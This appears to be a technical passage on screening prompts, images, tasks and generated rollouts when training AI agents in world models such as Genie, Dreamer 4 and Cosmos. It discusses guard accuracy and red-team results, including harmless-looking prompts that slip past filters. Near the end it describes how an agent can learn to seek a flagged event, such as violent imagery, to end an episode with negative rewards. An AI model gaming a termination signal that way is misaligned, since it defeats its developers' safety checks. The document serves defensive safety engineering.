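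The best measurements of this effect come from language models. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) studies reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and then score new answers during training. The initial policy generated the answers in those pairs. As training changes the policy, its answers become less like those the reward model learned from. The score keeps rising while the quality people perceive levels off or falls.

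Their remedy keeps the old labelled pairs but gives more weight to those the current policy is more likely to produce. With this method, a larger reward model used in place of human judges scored a small model's summaries above the reference ones 73.6% of the time, up from 62.9% with standard training. The improvement supports the view that the mismatch was harmful, although part of it came from other changes they made to the training at the same time.

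The problem is milder for a screening classifier if its verdicts do not affect the reward. The policy may still drift away from the classifier's test data, but training does not push it toward the classifier's mistakes, as it does when a flag lowers the reward.

The remedy also works poorly for long rollouts. With a frozen world model, the weight for an old rollout is the product of π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ) over all its steps, because the p and W terms cancel. In the earlier example of 1,200 actions, each 1% more likely under the new policy, that weight is about 150,000, so a single old rollout could outweigh thousands of others. Ackermann and colleagues had to flatten their weights heavily even for short texts. For minute-long rollouts, labeling a fresh sample from the current policy and testing the classifier again is probably more reliable.

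### Environments that a developer can review beforehand

Some environments can be inspected much more fully before an agent enters. World Labs, a company that builds 3D world models, describes one kind in *Atlas* (2026). From one or more images, Atlas can produce an explicit 3D scene, a stored description of shapes and surfaces. The company reports that a scene stays consistent however often the user changes the camera's path. A reviewer could therefore render every room from many angles, knowing that the agent will find the same room later. The review has to include whatever Atlas generated to fill gaps in the source images.

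World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes rebuilding a real task as a simulation. In one example, the same sequence of actions packs a box in the simulation and in reality, with closely matching results. The software then varies the scene's appearance, the arrangement of objects, the clutter, the physics, the robot's state and the camera's viewpoint, turning one task into thousands. If the developer fixes these variations before training, a program can render and check every starting scene. These checks don't cover what happens once the robot moves. For example, a kitchen with a knife on the counter may pass inspection, and the robot may then knock the knife onto a person.

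Reviewers can inspect environments written as code more fully, because they can read the rules and open every image and sound file. Many of these environments are also deterministic, so W is 1 for a single next state and 0 for all others. The game that Kieto used replays exactly from its random seed and the players' actions. But the policy still samples its actions and changes with every update, so one choice between two actions each second allows 2⁶⁰ possible sequences in a minute.

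The ways the parts combine remain unreviewed. Someone could approve every block in Minecraft and still miss an offensive symbol that a player builds from them. Rules that look sensible individually can also interact in ways their programmers missed, and video game speedrunners regularly exploit these interactions. Wang and colleagues note that a physics simulator may at least come with stated conditions under which it is valid, while a learned simulator depends on its data and on how well it generalizes.

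Genie's worlds have no list of objects and no readable rules, so before a session begins, a developer can inspect only the source video, the prompt and the starting image.

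## Screening prompts, starting images and tasks

An interactive world model needs a starting input before it can respond to actions. Genie starts from a text description or an image, and Dreamer 4 starts from a stretch of recorded play. An agent in training also needs a task. These inputs and tasks can exist before the first frame is generated, so a developer can screen them in advance, like the items in a fixed dataset. However, in the formula for the probability of a rollout, screening the starting input changes only p(s₀), the probability of starting from each state. The policy π and the world model W still produce everything that follows.

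### The prompt screen for Cosmos

NVIDIA screens text prompts for its Cosmos world models with a filter called pre-Guard. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* says the filter begins with a keyword search, which reduces each word of the prompt to its root, so that "knives" becomes "knife", and compares the roots with a fixed list of objectionable words. If any root matches, the filter rejects the whole prompt. The search catches different forms of a listed word but ignores context. If the list included "shoot", the search would block a prompt about shooting a basketball, and it would miss a violent scene described in ordinary words.

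Prompts that pass go to Aegis, a language model that NVIDIA fine-tuned from an earlier safety classifier, Llama Guard. Aegis classifies the prompt by its meaning. Cosmos uses the defensive version of Aegis, which is stricter than the permissive one. NVIDIA blocks a prompt if Aegis places it in any of 11 categories: violence, sexual content, criminal planning, weapons, substance abuse, suicide, child sexual abuse material, hatred, harassment, threats and profanity. The user then gets an error message instead of a video.

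These categories are better suited to a public video generator than to agent training. A robot learning to hand over a kitchen knife or help an injured person needs scenes that a strict filter might reject. None of the categories covers impossible physics or faulty rewards.

NVIDIA also had a red team (a group that tries to make a system fail) attack the guardrails. The team tested more than 10,000 prompt-video pairs, and trained annotators rated each video for several kinds of harm on a scale from 1 to 5. NVIDIA gives no recall or false-alarm rate for pre-Guard, but tests of the original Llama Guard give a rough idea of what such a classifier can do. *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an average F1 score of 0.85 for it across seven sets of text prompts, with a range from 0.68 to 0.95. Aegis could score quite differently on video prompts, because it has had further training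 and the test sets consist mostly of requests to chatbots.

The text a user types may also differ from the text the world model receives. Cosmos includes a language model that rewrites prompts in more detail, and Genie 4 relies on Gemini to interpret complicated ones. A developer who screens only the user's version will miss anything the rewriting adds.

### Google's rules for Genie's inputs

Google publishes less about how it screens Genie's inputs. In the Project Genie app, users can describe an environment and a character, upload an image or pick a Street View location. According to Google's help page, a world may fail to generate because the input violates the company's policy on prohibited uses, too many people are using the service, or the location is unsupported. The page also mentions precautions to protect minors and uploaded photos of people. Counting every failed generation as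 a policy refusal would therefore overestimate how much the screen blocks.

That page still describes Genie 3. For Genie 4, Google DeepMind mentions guardrails, internal evaluations and trusted testers who had the model before its wider release. It does not give the evaluation results. An outsider can tell that Google refuses some inputs, but not how many unwanted ones get through.

More is known about Veo, Google's model for generating ordinary video. Google Cloud runs safety filters on all the text, images and video that customers supply to Veo. A refusal can come with a code for the category, such as violence, hate or a realistic likeness of a prominent person. Codes like these would help a developer find a rule that rejects too many harmless worlds, though Veo's codes don't show how Genie's guardrails work.

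### One verdict for many rollouts

Screening an opening prompt adds no delay per frame, because it finishes before generation starts. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) timed both steps for a model that generates a five-second video in seven chunks and releases each chunk as soon as it is ready. Checking the prompt took 0.04 seconds, while generating the video took 13.1 seconds. A developer who generates 1,000 rollouts from one prompt needs to check that prompt only once.

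Slow checks are also practical, because one check covers every rollout that starts from a prompt. At two minutes each, reading 5,000 prompts takes about 167 hours, or roughly a week's work for four people. But a screening mistake also affects every rollout from that prompt, so a single error can let in 1,000 bad rollouts or remove 1,000 good ones.

Cao and colleagues filtered prompts by asking a video language model whether to refuse each one. The filter blocked 366 of 374 unsafe prompts and none of 225 harmless ones. The researchers' automatic judge flagged none of the videos generated from the eight unsafe prompts that passed. Without a filter, videos from unsafe prompts averaged 46 harmful frames out of 81. This result would be hard to improve on, but every unsafe prompt in the test named the harm it requested.

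### Harmless requests that produce unwanted video

Prompts often lead to unwanted content without mentioning it. In 2023, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues documented this for image generators with I2P, a collection of prompts that people had written for such models. Many of the prompts did not explicitly ask for anything inappropriate but still produced inappropriate images.

Cao and colleagues found the same problem in video. They wrote 509 requests that never name any harm. The filter that had blocked 98% of the explicit requests blocked only 22% of these, and the judge found harm in 21% of the resulting videos. (In a separate check against human reviewers, 96% of the judge's flags were correct and it caught 83% of the harmful chunks, if borderline cases count as harmful.)

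Of these requests, 130 were plainly harmless but dealt with risky subjects. The judge found harm in 23.8% of the videos generated from them (95% confidence interval 17.3% to 31.9%). It also flagged 2.7% of the videos from 225 ordinary requests, which Cao and colleagues treat as its false-alarm rate. None of the 130 requests asked for harm, so even a perfect reading of their text could not have found any. A developer could refuse all requests on risky subjects, but that would remove about three harmless videos for every harmful one.

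Cao and colleagues report how many requests the filter blocked and how many videos were harmful, but not how many of the blocked requests produced harmful videos. The filter's recall is therefore unknown, but the figures set an upper limit on it for the group labelled "compositional". The filter blocked 11 of that group's 132 requests, and 22 of the videos were harmful. Even if all 11 blocks were correct, the filter missed at least half of the harmful videos.

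The 23.8% figure is also ambiguous because each request produced only one video. A quarter of the requests might go wrong nearly every time, or nearly all of them might go wrong a quarter of the time. A developer can tell which is true by generating several trial worlds from each prompt before approving it. If a prompt leads to unwanted content in 23.8% of its rollouts, ten trials have a 93% chance of including at least one such rollout. If it does so in 1% of them, the chance is less than 10%. The results apply only to the policy that acted in the trials.

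### Starting images

A starting image settles many details that a text prompt leaves open. Google said at Project Genie's launch that the app shows users a picture of their world before they enter and lets them change it. Someone can check this picture for prohibited content, but it shows only one view and is just one of the 1,440 frames in a minute of video at 24 frames a second.

Automated checks of images can be much weaker than checks of text. Yu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 Vision, a version of the classifier that accepts images. Its average F1 score was 0.86 on text prompts and 0.42 on prompts that combined text with an image. On images alone it scored zero, meaning it correctly flagged no unsafe images. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.45 on the combined prompts and 0.55 on images. Yu and colleagues trained their own model on roughly equal amounts of all three types of input, and its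 larger version scored 0.88 on the combined prompts and 0.74 on images. The scores come from different test sets, so some of the gap may reflect how hard each set is. Still, developers should test a guard on images before relying on it to screen them.

An image and a prompt can also be harmless separately but harmful together. For *SafeGen-Bench*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 392 pairs of starting images and text prompts that they expected to produce unsafe video. One image shows hands next to a knife, and the resulting video is harmless if the prompt is about chopping vegetables but harmful if it is about self-injury.

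Ma and colleagues used one guard to check the prompts and another to check the images. They report an 80% failure rate across seven of their ten categories. The guards did better on self-harm, privacy and sexual content, where the text more often revealed the harm. Some of the prompts openly ask for violence, so the 80% also covers pairs that look harmful. The result is a good reason to give one classifier both the image and the text, though Ma and colleagues did not test a combined guard.

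They also ran the pairs through five video models, all of them old by now, and had GPT-4o rate how unsafe the videos were. The least safe model averaged 44.5 and the safest 17.1. The safest model also had the lowest average quality score of the five. It was safer partly because it was less capable, since a model that cannot follow a prompt will often fail to produce the harmful action. A developer who switches to a better world model should therefore test old prompts again, because a prompt that used to fail may now produce the harmful action.

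### What changes when an agent steers

In these studies, nobody controls the video through actions, but part of the result probably carries over to worlds that an agent steers, because a world model also has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out. For example, a prompt for a quiet shopping street doesn't specify what is inside the shops. If the agent opens a door, the model has to generate a room, and it will draw on whatever its training video contained, even if the prompt and the action are both harmless.

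The percentages are much less likely to carry over. Cao and colleagues' main test used a small model and five-second videos, while a one-minute rollout gives unwanted content 12 times as long to appear. An agent that explores widely may encounter more of it than a fixed camera would show, and one that spends the whole minute sorting boxes may encounter less.

In Ma and colleagues' knife example, the text determines what the hands do, but in an interactive world the policy can determine it. The developer could approve the image of the knife and a prompt about cooking, and an untrained policy could still swing the knife at someone, which nothing in the opening prompt would have revealed.

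Developers can try to limit what the model invents by listing unwanted content in the prompt. Several of Google DeepMind's sample prompts for Genie 4 list things to leave out, such as readable text or modern objects. This may make unwanted content rarer, but someone still has to check whether the model followed the instruction.

### Prompts sent during a session

When Google launched Project Genie in January 2026, users could not change a world with new text once they were inside. In November, Rivas and Kumar announced Genie 4 along with real-time editing, which lets users send live prompts that alter events, camera angles or sound. Approving the opening prompt therefore no longer covers all the text that shapes the world. With one live prompt every ten seconds, a one-minute session needs six checks instead of one.

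Cao and colleagues tested what a filter that runs only at the start of a video would miss. They replaced the prompt in the second or third of seven chunks in 360 videos. The judge found harm in 33.8% of the 240 videos where the new prompt was unsafe, compared with 5.0% of the 120 where it was harmless.

Checking a live prompt does not have to interrupt the video, because the world model can keep generating under the old prompt until the check finishes. At 24 frames a second, a check that takes 0.04 seconds delays the change by about one frame. The check must finish before the model receives the new prompt, however. Cao and colleagues point out that a harmful chunk, once generated, stays in the model's memory and influences the next chunks, even if someone changes the prompt.

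Live prompts are also harder to classify by their wording. "Let go" is harmless if a character is holding a balloon but harmful if the character is holding someone over a cliff. A useful check would need the earlier prompts and probably the current frame, so it would take longer than checking the wording alone.

In training, the developer usually chooses which live prompts to send, and could restrict them to a list of 50 approved events. The developer could easily check each event and all 2,500 ordered pairs. But a session with five live prompts has 50⁵ (about 312 million) possible sequences, and the agent's actions between prompts add more variation.

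Sometimes a model writes the live prompts, as in Google DeepMind's robotics experiments, where Genie 4 receives Gemini's plan as captions. A developer can screen the whole plan at once if it is complete before the session starts, but needs to check each revision separately if the planning model changes the steps in response to what happens.

### Rollouts that start from recorded video

Dreamer 4 takes no text prompt, and each rollout opens with recorded play from its dataset, so a thorough screen of the dataset covers the opening as well. Similarly, NVIDIA first trained some Cosmos models to continue a video without any text. Pre-Guard checks only text, so the remaining safeguard for such a model is post-Guard, NVIDIA's filter for generated video.

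A clip can be acceptable as training data but a poor starting point for rollouts. Suppose a recording shows a player come within one step of a pool of lava and then step back. The dataset contains only that outcome, but 1,000 rollouts that start at the edge of the lava will have many outcomes, and an unskilled agent will fall in repeatedly. Some of that practice is useful, so the developer may prefer to use the clip less often rather than remove it.

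The opening also becomes less predictive of a rollout's content over time. Dreamer 4's memory covers 9.6 seconds, so in a longer rollout the last recorded frame eventually drops out of memory. After that, the model predicts only from frames it generated itself.

### Tasks

One person could read Dreamer 4's 20 tasks in a few minutes. Other agents have longer lists, and SIMA 2 can practise on tasks set by a Gemini model, so new ones may appear during training. A safety classifier can check for harmful tasks, but it may miss tasks that are impossible in the chosen world or already complete when the rollout begins. For example, an agent told to put a cup on a table could earn a reward for doing nothing if the cup is already there.

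A developer has to name such faults explicitly, because guard models are poor at recognizing problems outside the categories they are given. Yu and colleagues removed half of the categories from several safety lists and tested whether models could tell when an unsafe item fitted none of the remaining ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to assign such items to a remaining category anyway, and its F1 scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.43. The larger version of ProGuard, which they trained for this problem, scored between 0.57 and 0.68.

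A task may be impossible or already complete in a given opening, so the developer has to check each task against each opening. With 1,000 openings and 20 tasks, a model could check all 20,000 pairs before training starts, in about five and a half hours at one second per pair. It could detect that a cup is already on the table when the task is to put it there, but not whether the learned reward model will later misclassify a cup beside the table as being on it.

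## Checking a rollout while it is being generated

A check that runs during a rollout has to keep up with the world model. Genie 3 generates 24 frames a second, which leaves 41.7 milliseconds for each frame, and Dreamer 4 generates 21, which leaves 47.6 milliseconds. In a live session, the check must meet these limits because a person watching will notice if the picture stalls.

Training allows more time for checks, because a developer can pause a generated world for a minute between two frames without changing the agent's experience. The developer can also run many rollouts in parallel, which together produce experience much faster than real time. The limit is therefore throughput, the number of frames that a given set of chips can generate and check per second.

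Checking during generation can also save computation. If a check flags a Dreamer 4 rollout at frame 300 of 1,200, stopping there saves about 43 seconds on one chip, though stopping early also changes what the agent learns.

### When to check

Suppose a check takes 30 milliseconds per frame and the world model generates frames at Dreamer 4's speed. The developer can delay each frame until the previous one has been checked, check only every tenth frame, or run the check on another chip and accept that the results will arrive after later frames have been generated.

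| Schedule | Frames checked | Speed of one rollout | Chip time per frame | Verdict on a checked frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for each verdict | All | 12.9 frames a second | 77.6 ms | Before the next frame |
| Check every tenth frame | 10% | 19.8 frames a second | 50.6 ms | Before the next frame |
| Let verdicts trail | All | 21 frames a second | 77.6 ms | During the next frame |

Trailing verdicts let a single rollout run at full speed, but they don't save any computing. Each frame still needs 77.6 milliseconds of chip time, even if the checking chip processes other rollouts when it would otherwise be idle. The delay does little harm in training, because if verdicts trail by 24 frames, the developer wastes at most 24 frames of generation, and only in rollouts that the check flags.

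Checking fewer frames saves computation but can miss short events. Cao and colleagues give an upper limit of kd/N on the chance that a check sampling k of N frames includes any part of an event lasting d frames. If the check samples 120 of 1,200 frames and the event lasts three frames, the limit is 30%.

A trailing check also has to keep up with generation on average. If it took 60 milliseconds per frame, one checking chip would fall further behind with every frame, and its last result on a 1,200-frame rollout would arrive about 15 seconds after the rollout ended. The developer would need a second checking chip or a faster check.

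Developers of language models face the same problem when they use a guard such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers or Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Stream to check an answer before the model has finished writing it. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures the delay as the time a guard needs for one decision divided by the time the language model takes to produce one token. A guard keeps up if this ratio is below 1, so one that is comfortably fast for one model may be close to its limit with a faster one. For the 60-millisecond check and Dreamer 4, the ratio is 1.26.

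### Checks on single images

The simplest check is to screen each image on its own. If the agent learns from latent states, the developer has to decode them into images first. Dreamer 4's decoder can do this frame by frame while the rollout runs, because it uses only the current frame and earlier ones.

NVIDIA's post-Guard, the output filter for its Cosmos world models, checks every frame of a generated video. An existing vision model called SigLIP turns each frame into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the image, and a small classifier assigns the embedding to one of several safe or unsafe classes. If any frame falls into an unsafe class, post-Guard flags the whole video.

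According to *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI*, NVIDIA trained the classifier on frames from its video dataset, labelled by a vision-language model, and on videos that the Cosmos models generated to cover rare cases. Human annotators labelled a portion of the data as a reference. NVIDIA balanced the data to limit both misses and false alarms, but its description of the filter gives no speed, recall or false-alarm rate.

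Post-Guard also pixelates any face larger than 20 by 20 pixels, which protects privacy when people watch the video. The pixelation would not affect an agent like Dreamer 4, which learns from the latent states and never receives the altered image.

### How false alarms add up

When a single frame can condemn a whole rollout, even a tiny error rate matters. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless frame in 10,000. The chance that it wrongly flags a harmless rollout of 1,200 frames is

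1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 11%

if its errors are independent. To wrongly flag only 1% of harmless rollouts, the classifier could make no more than about one error in 120,000 frames.

Errors usually aren't independent. Neighbouring frames look alike, so a classifier that misjudges one will often misjudge the next. If errors always came in blocks of 20 frames, a 1,200-frame rollout would have only 60 separate chances for a false alarm, and the classifier would wrongly flag about 0.6% of harmless rollouts.

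Results from Cao and colleagues suggest that real errors fall in between. Their automatic judge, which combines five detectors, flagged 0.89% of the chunks in harmless videos. With seven chunks per video, independent errors would affect about 6% of the videos, but the judge flagged 3.1%. This estimate is rough because it is based on only about seven flagged videos out of 225.

A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring several flagged frames in a row, but this misses brief events. The developer can also send flagged frames to a slower, more accurate check before stopping the rollout.

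### Events that no single frame shows

Some unwanted events consist of ordinary frames in a particular order. Cao and colleagues' examples are a hand reaching toward a stove and a person stepping over a railing. A classifier that scores each frame separately and averages the scores gives the same result whatever order the frames are in, so it can't distinguish a person climbing over a railing toward a drop from the same person climbing back to safety. Frame order also matters for impossible events, such as structures that nobody built suddenly appearing in Oasis.

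Video guards examine several frames together. *SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 8 billion parameters. A small network first splits the video into events and picks one frame from each. The main model then compares these frames with written safety policies, flags any of six categories of harm and explains its decision. SafeWatch took 3.9 seconds per video on average. Its accuracy on the benchmark across the six categories was 72.6% for real videos and 72.0% for generated ones, compared with 43.4% and 44.8% for GPT-4o. However, the same team built this benchmark and trained SafeWatch on videos from the same collection.

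*SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) retested SafeWatch on the generated videos and measured an average accuracy of 59.5%. This average includes a seventh category, for safe videos, but SafeWatch also scored much lower on some of the original six. For example, it recognized only 23.1% of the videos of illegal activity, down from 76.2% in its developers' own test.

Their newer guard, SafeLens, works in two stages. A small classifier reads the internal state of a vision-language model and gives a verdict in about 0.04 seconds. If the classifier is less than 90% confident, the model receives descriptions of the frames and writes out its reasoning before deciding. SafeLens averaged 76.7% accuracy. It took an average of 1.76 seconds per video on a B200, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100, and Genie 3 generates 42 frames in that time.

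SafeLens has a serious weakness for screening that the average doesn't show. It labelled only 79.5% of the safe videos as safe, so it raised false alarms on about a fifth of them. At that rate, if one rollout in 100 were unwanted, it would flag about 20 harmless rollouts for every unwanted one it examined. In the same test, SafeWatch labelled 90.8% of the safe videos correctly. SafeLens also samples at most one frame per second, so it can easily miss a brief event.

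Written reasoning accounts for most of SafeLens's running time. The fast stage alone scored 73.1%, while the slow stage alone scored 76.7% and took about 5 seconds. Research on text guards suggests that classifiers often don't need written reasoning. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same language model on the same data with and without it. The average F1 score was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. A smaller classifier with 395 million parameters scored 82.90, using about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning guard.

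Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) argue in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* that reasoning does help. They trained a guard to reason in its internal states instead of in words, and it matched a guard that writes out its reasoning while running 12.9 times faster. Na's comparison is better evidence about whether reasoning helps, because nothing else differed between the two versions. Both studies used finished text, and the SafeLens result suggests that reasoning may raise scores by a few points on video. Whether or not reasoning helps, a developer with tens of milliseconds per frame has good reason to try a guard without written reasoning first.

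### Using a fast score to direct a slow check

Two-stage screening, which developers use on fixed datasets, can also run while a model generates video. Cao and colleagues tested it on the video model from their prompt experiments, which generates 81 frames in seven chunks. After each chunk, a small network reads the model's internal state and calculates a score in 1.8 milliseconds, before the decoder turns the chunk into images. If the score passes a threshold, a video-language model takes 322 milliseconds to examine the decoded chunk. The system stops the video only if the video-language model confirms the harm.

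The evaluation measured how many harmful frames each method released for unsafe prompts and how many frames the detectors had to examine for harmless ones.

| Method | Harmful frames released per unsafe video | Frames examined per harmless video |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 46.25 | 0 |
| Image classifier on every frame | 9.36 | 80.3 |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 80.1 |
| Video model on chunks chosen by the score | 2.35 | 5.3 |
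| Video model on random chunks | 37.20 | 4.8 |
| Score alone, with no second check | 6.61 | 0 |

Choosing chunks by score kept most of the benefit of checking every chunk, with about a fifteenth of the work. Choosing them at random achieved little, so the saving depends on the score. An image classifier that examined every frame let through ten times as many harmful frames as the video model, which supports the point about frame order, although some of the difference may reflect a weaker classifier. Harmful sequences of actions were the hardest category for all the detectors.

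The video model had an unfair advantage in this test because it was also part of the automatic judge that decided which frames were harmful. Cao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with labels from SafeWatch, and the methods ranked in the same order. They also had people label 70 complete videos. By those labels, the average number of harmful frames released was 48.6 with no check, 3.1 when only chunks chosen by score were checked, and 1.2 when every chunk was checked.

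Longer videos were harder to screen. When the model generated 249 frames instead of 81, the score-based method released 8.78 harmful frames out of 134. Lowering the threshold made the video model examine about 20 frames per harmless video instead of about seven, and reduced the number of harmful frames released to 3.76.

The score was less useful when the prompt never named the harm. In those videos it reduced the average number of harmful frames from 7.91 to 3.26, but an image classifier sampling two frames a second reduced it to 2.08. Training the score on similar prompts closed part of the gap. This weakness matters for agent training, where unwanted content will usually appear without anyone asking for it. The score also worked on a second video system, but all the systems tested came from the same family of models.

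Their timings can be used to estimate how much time such a check would add to imagination training. For each chunk of about 12 frames, the model takes 1,245 milliseconds to generate latent states and update its memory, and another 629 to decode them. An agent that learns from latent states would not need the decoding, so checking every chunk with the video model would add 951 milliseconds for decoding and checking, making each chunk take 76% longer. If the score were used to select which chunks to check, harmless rollouts would take only about 5% longer, provided the decoder could start at a flagged chunk without decoding the earlier ones.

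### Checks on latent states

A classifier that runs directly on latent states avoids decoding. Dreamer 4's reward head already predicts rewards from the world model's internal output, and a developer could add a similar head that predicts unwanted content. Since the world model's memory covers several seconds, the new head could use recent events as well as the current frame.

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced latent shielding, an early method of this kind. The method adds a classifier to an earlier version of Dreamer and trains it together with the world model. The classifier takes a latent state as input and learns from labels that record whether the agent broke a safety rule at that moment, such as by entering a red square on a grid. Before each action, the world model generates 20 short futures. If the classifier finds a violation in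 too many of them, the shield checks other actions until it finds one that looks safe.

On a fixed grid, the shielded agent broke the rule an average of 0.30 times per 500-step test episode, while an unshielded agent broke it 2.25 times. On newly generated grids, the averages were 4.50 and 33.7. The shielded agent also earned more reward. He and colleagues also replaced the normal reward with a penalty whenever a violation occurred or the shield intervened, which may account for some of the improvement.

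The shield checked actions before they reached the actual grid world, but the policy trained in imagined rollouts without the shield. These results are evidence that a classifier can recognize violations in latent states, but they do not show whether screening imagined rollouts would produce a better agent. SafeDreamer, a later system, also trains its world model with safety labels. Wang and colleagues list SafeDreamer among the defences that act while an agent plans.

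More recent work applies the idea to robots, under the name latent safety filters. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) deals with failures that are hard to define by position and speed, such as spilling a liquid. Its classifier reads a latent state of 544 numbers and decides whether a failure has occurred. A second network, the value function, estimates how close the robot is to a failure it can no longer avoid, as *AnySafe* (2025) explains. One common version has this form:

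Q(z, a) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

Here z is the current latent state, a is the proposed action, and z′ and a′ are the next state and action. The classifier's output ℓ(z) is negative in a failure and positive otherwise. Q is the lowest value of ℓ that the robot will encounter if it chooses its later actions as safely as possible. A negative Q means the robot has already failed or can no longer avoid failing.

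A screen that uses Q could give earlier warning than one that uses only the classifier ℓ. When a cup is sliding off a table, ℓ is still positive but Q may already be negative, so the developer could stop the rollout before the cup breaks. But if the agent is supposed to learn from broken cups, the classifier alone would be a better choice.

Both networks need labelled examples of failures. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025), the labels come from a simulator that tracks the true state. A developer with only recorded video could label the frames with an image classifier, convert them to latent states, and train on those. But if the developer has already deleted all the prohibited images from the source data, the latent classifier has no examples of failures to learn from, so it makes sense to keep some of those images for training the classifier and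 leave them out of the world model's training data.

### What a latent state can leave out

A latent classifier can use only the information in the latent state. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* with a robot that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. With a filter trained on ordinary camera images, the robot failed in 17 of 20 trials. With infrared images added, it succeeded every time.

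A simple classifier reading the camera-based latent states correctly labelled 87% of the test examples as safe or overheated. But most of the examples were safe, which made the classifier look better than it was. When both classes counted equally, its accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer testing a screen for rare content should therefore report recall and false alarms separately.

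Sometimes the latent state shows a failure once it happens but gives no warning of it. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues had the robot tilt an opaque bottle that might contain rice, and ran 50 trials with the bottle full. In over half of the action sequences that went on to cause a spill, the camera-based model put the chance of a spill below 20%. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake only once. A screen that checks each state after it appears would not need to predict the spill, so this is mainly a problem for checks meant to stop a rollout early.

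Information can also disappear when the encoder compresses an image. If a safe situation and an unsafe one end up with the same latent state, no classifier reading that state can tell them apart. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, turn this into a measurement. They sort recorded transitions (a situation together with an action) into cells, so that each cell contains similar latent states and similar actions. They then calculate the overlap:

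overlap = safe transitions in cells that also contain an unsafe one / all safe transitions

If the filter makes one decision per cell, it can reject every unsafe transition in the data only by rejecting every cell that contains one, including the safe transitions in those cells. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe transitions it can reject. If 120 of 1,000 safe transitions share a cell with an unsafe one, the filter must reject at least 12% of the safe transitions. A real classifier can distinguish transitions within a cell, unless their latent states are identical.

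Mootz and colleagues also set a threshold for each filter so that the chance of accepting an unsafe action stays below a chosen level. This takes only 19 unsafe transitions for a level of 5%, or 99 for 1%. The guarantee holds only if later unsafe actions resemble the ones used to set the threshold, so the developer would have to set the threshold again as the policy changes.

One navigation experiment compared three designs. The first adds a classifier to a finished world model, the second uses safety labels while training the world model itself, and the third trains a separate encoder on camera images just for safety. The separate encoder had the least overlap, rejected the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

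That advantage probably would not carry over fully to imagination training. A separate encoder helps by reading details in the camera image that the world model has discarded, but the images in an imagined rollout are decoded from the latent state and can't recover those details. Using the safety labels while training the world model looks more promising there, because it makes the model more likely to keep the relevant details.

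Lost information is less of a concern when screening for prohibited imagery in a model like Dreamer 4, because its latent states must contain enough detail to rebuild each frame. Anything clearly visible in the decoded image must be present in the latent states in some form. World models that predict only what a task requires are riskier, and Wang and colleagues warn that they may omit facts that matter for safety.

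Internal states can also lag behind the images. When Cao and colleagues replaced a harmless prompt with an unsafe one partway through a video, choosing chunks by score reduced the average number of harmful frames from 10.93 to 6.63, while checking every chunk with the video model reduced it to 1.48. They explain that the generator's memory still contained the harmless opening, so the images changed before the internal state did. After a live prompt, a developer should therefore check the next few chunks with the video model, whatever their scores.

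Errors in the world model are harder for a latent classifier to find. In one example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a robot is about to fail in an unfamiliar situation, but the world model predicts that it will suddenly jump to a safe position. A failure classifier would accept the predicted state because the robot is safe there. An agent trained on such rollouts could learn that the dangerous action has no consequences.

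*When World Models Lie* (2026) handles model error by comparing the world model's predicted latent state with the one inferred from the robot's latest observation. The filter becomes more cautious as recent errors grow. Imagination training provides no new real observations, so a developer could make this comparison only on recorded sequences or by occasionally running the policy in the real environment.

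## What the agent learns when a rollout is cut or dropped

When a check flags part of an imagined rollout, the developer can end the rollout there as if the episode were over, or cut it there and estimate the reward still to come. The developer can also leave the flagged steps out of the update, generate a replacement, subtract a penalty from the reward, or drop the whole rollout. These responses teach the agent different things because they change the returns for earlier actions or which returns the agent learns from.

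### Ending a rollout or cutting it

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes termination from truncation. All future rewards are zero after a termination, but a truncated episode would have continued, so the algorithm adds an estimate of the remaining value. In Dreamer 4's formula for the return, the term c is 0 for a termination and 1 otherwise.

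Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.15 at every step and expects this to continue. With Dreamer 4's discount of 0.997, the expected rewards add up to 0.15 / (1 − 0.997), or 50. The state before the flag therefore has a value of 50, and so does the next state. If the developer cuts the rollout and uses the estimate, the learning target for the state before the flag is

0.15 + 0.997 × 50 = 50

This equals the current value, so nothing changes. If the developer treats the flag as a true ending, the target is

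0.15 + 0.997 × 0 = 0.15

The result is 49.85 lower than the agent expected, so it learns to avoid the state.

With all the signs reversed, the agent loses 0.15 at every step and both states have a value of −50. Cutting with an estimate gives a target of −50, so again nothing changes. A true ending raises the target to −0.15 because it stops the losses, so the agent learns to seek the flag. If the flag marks violent imagery, the agent learns to produce that imagery to end the episode.

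Dreamer 4's task rewards are never negative, so they would not cause this reversal, but it is a realistic risk in robotics. *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) trains a walking robot with a reward that subtracts points for joint torque, abrupt changes of action and unwanted contacts. If those deductions outweigh what an unskilled early policy earns, the policy does best by ending the episode.

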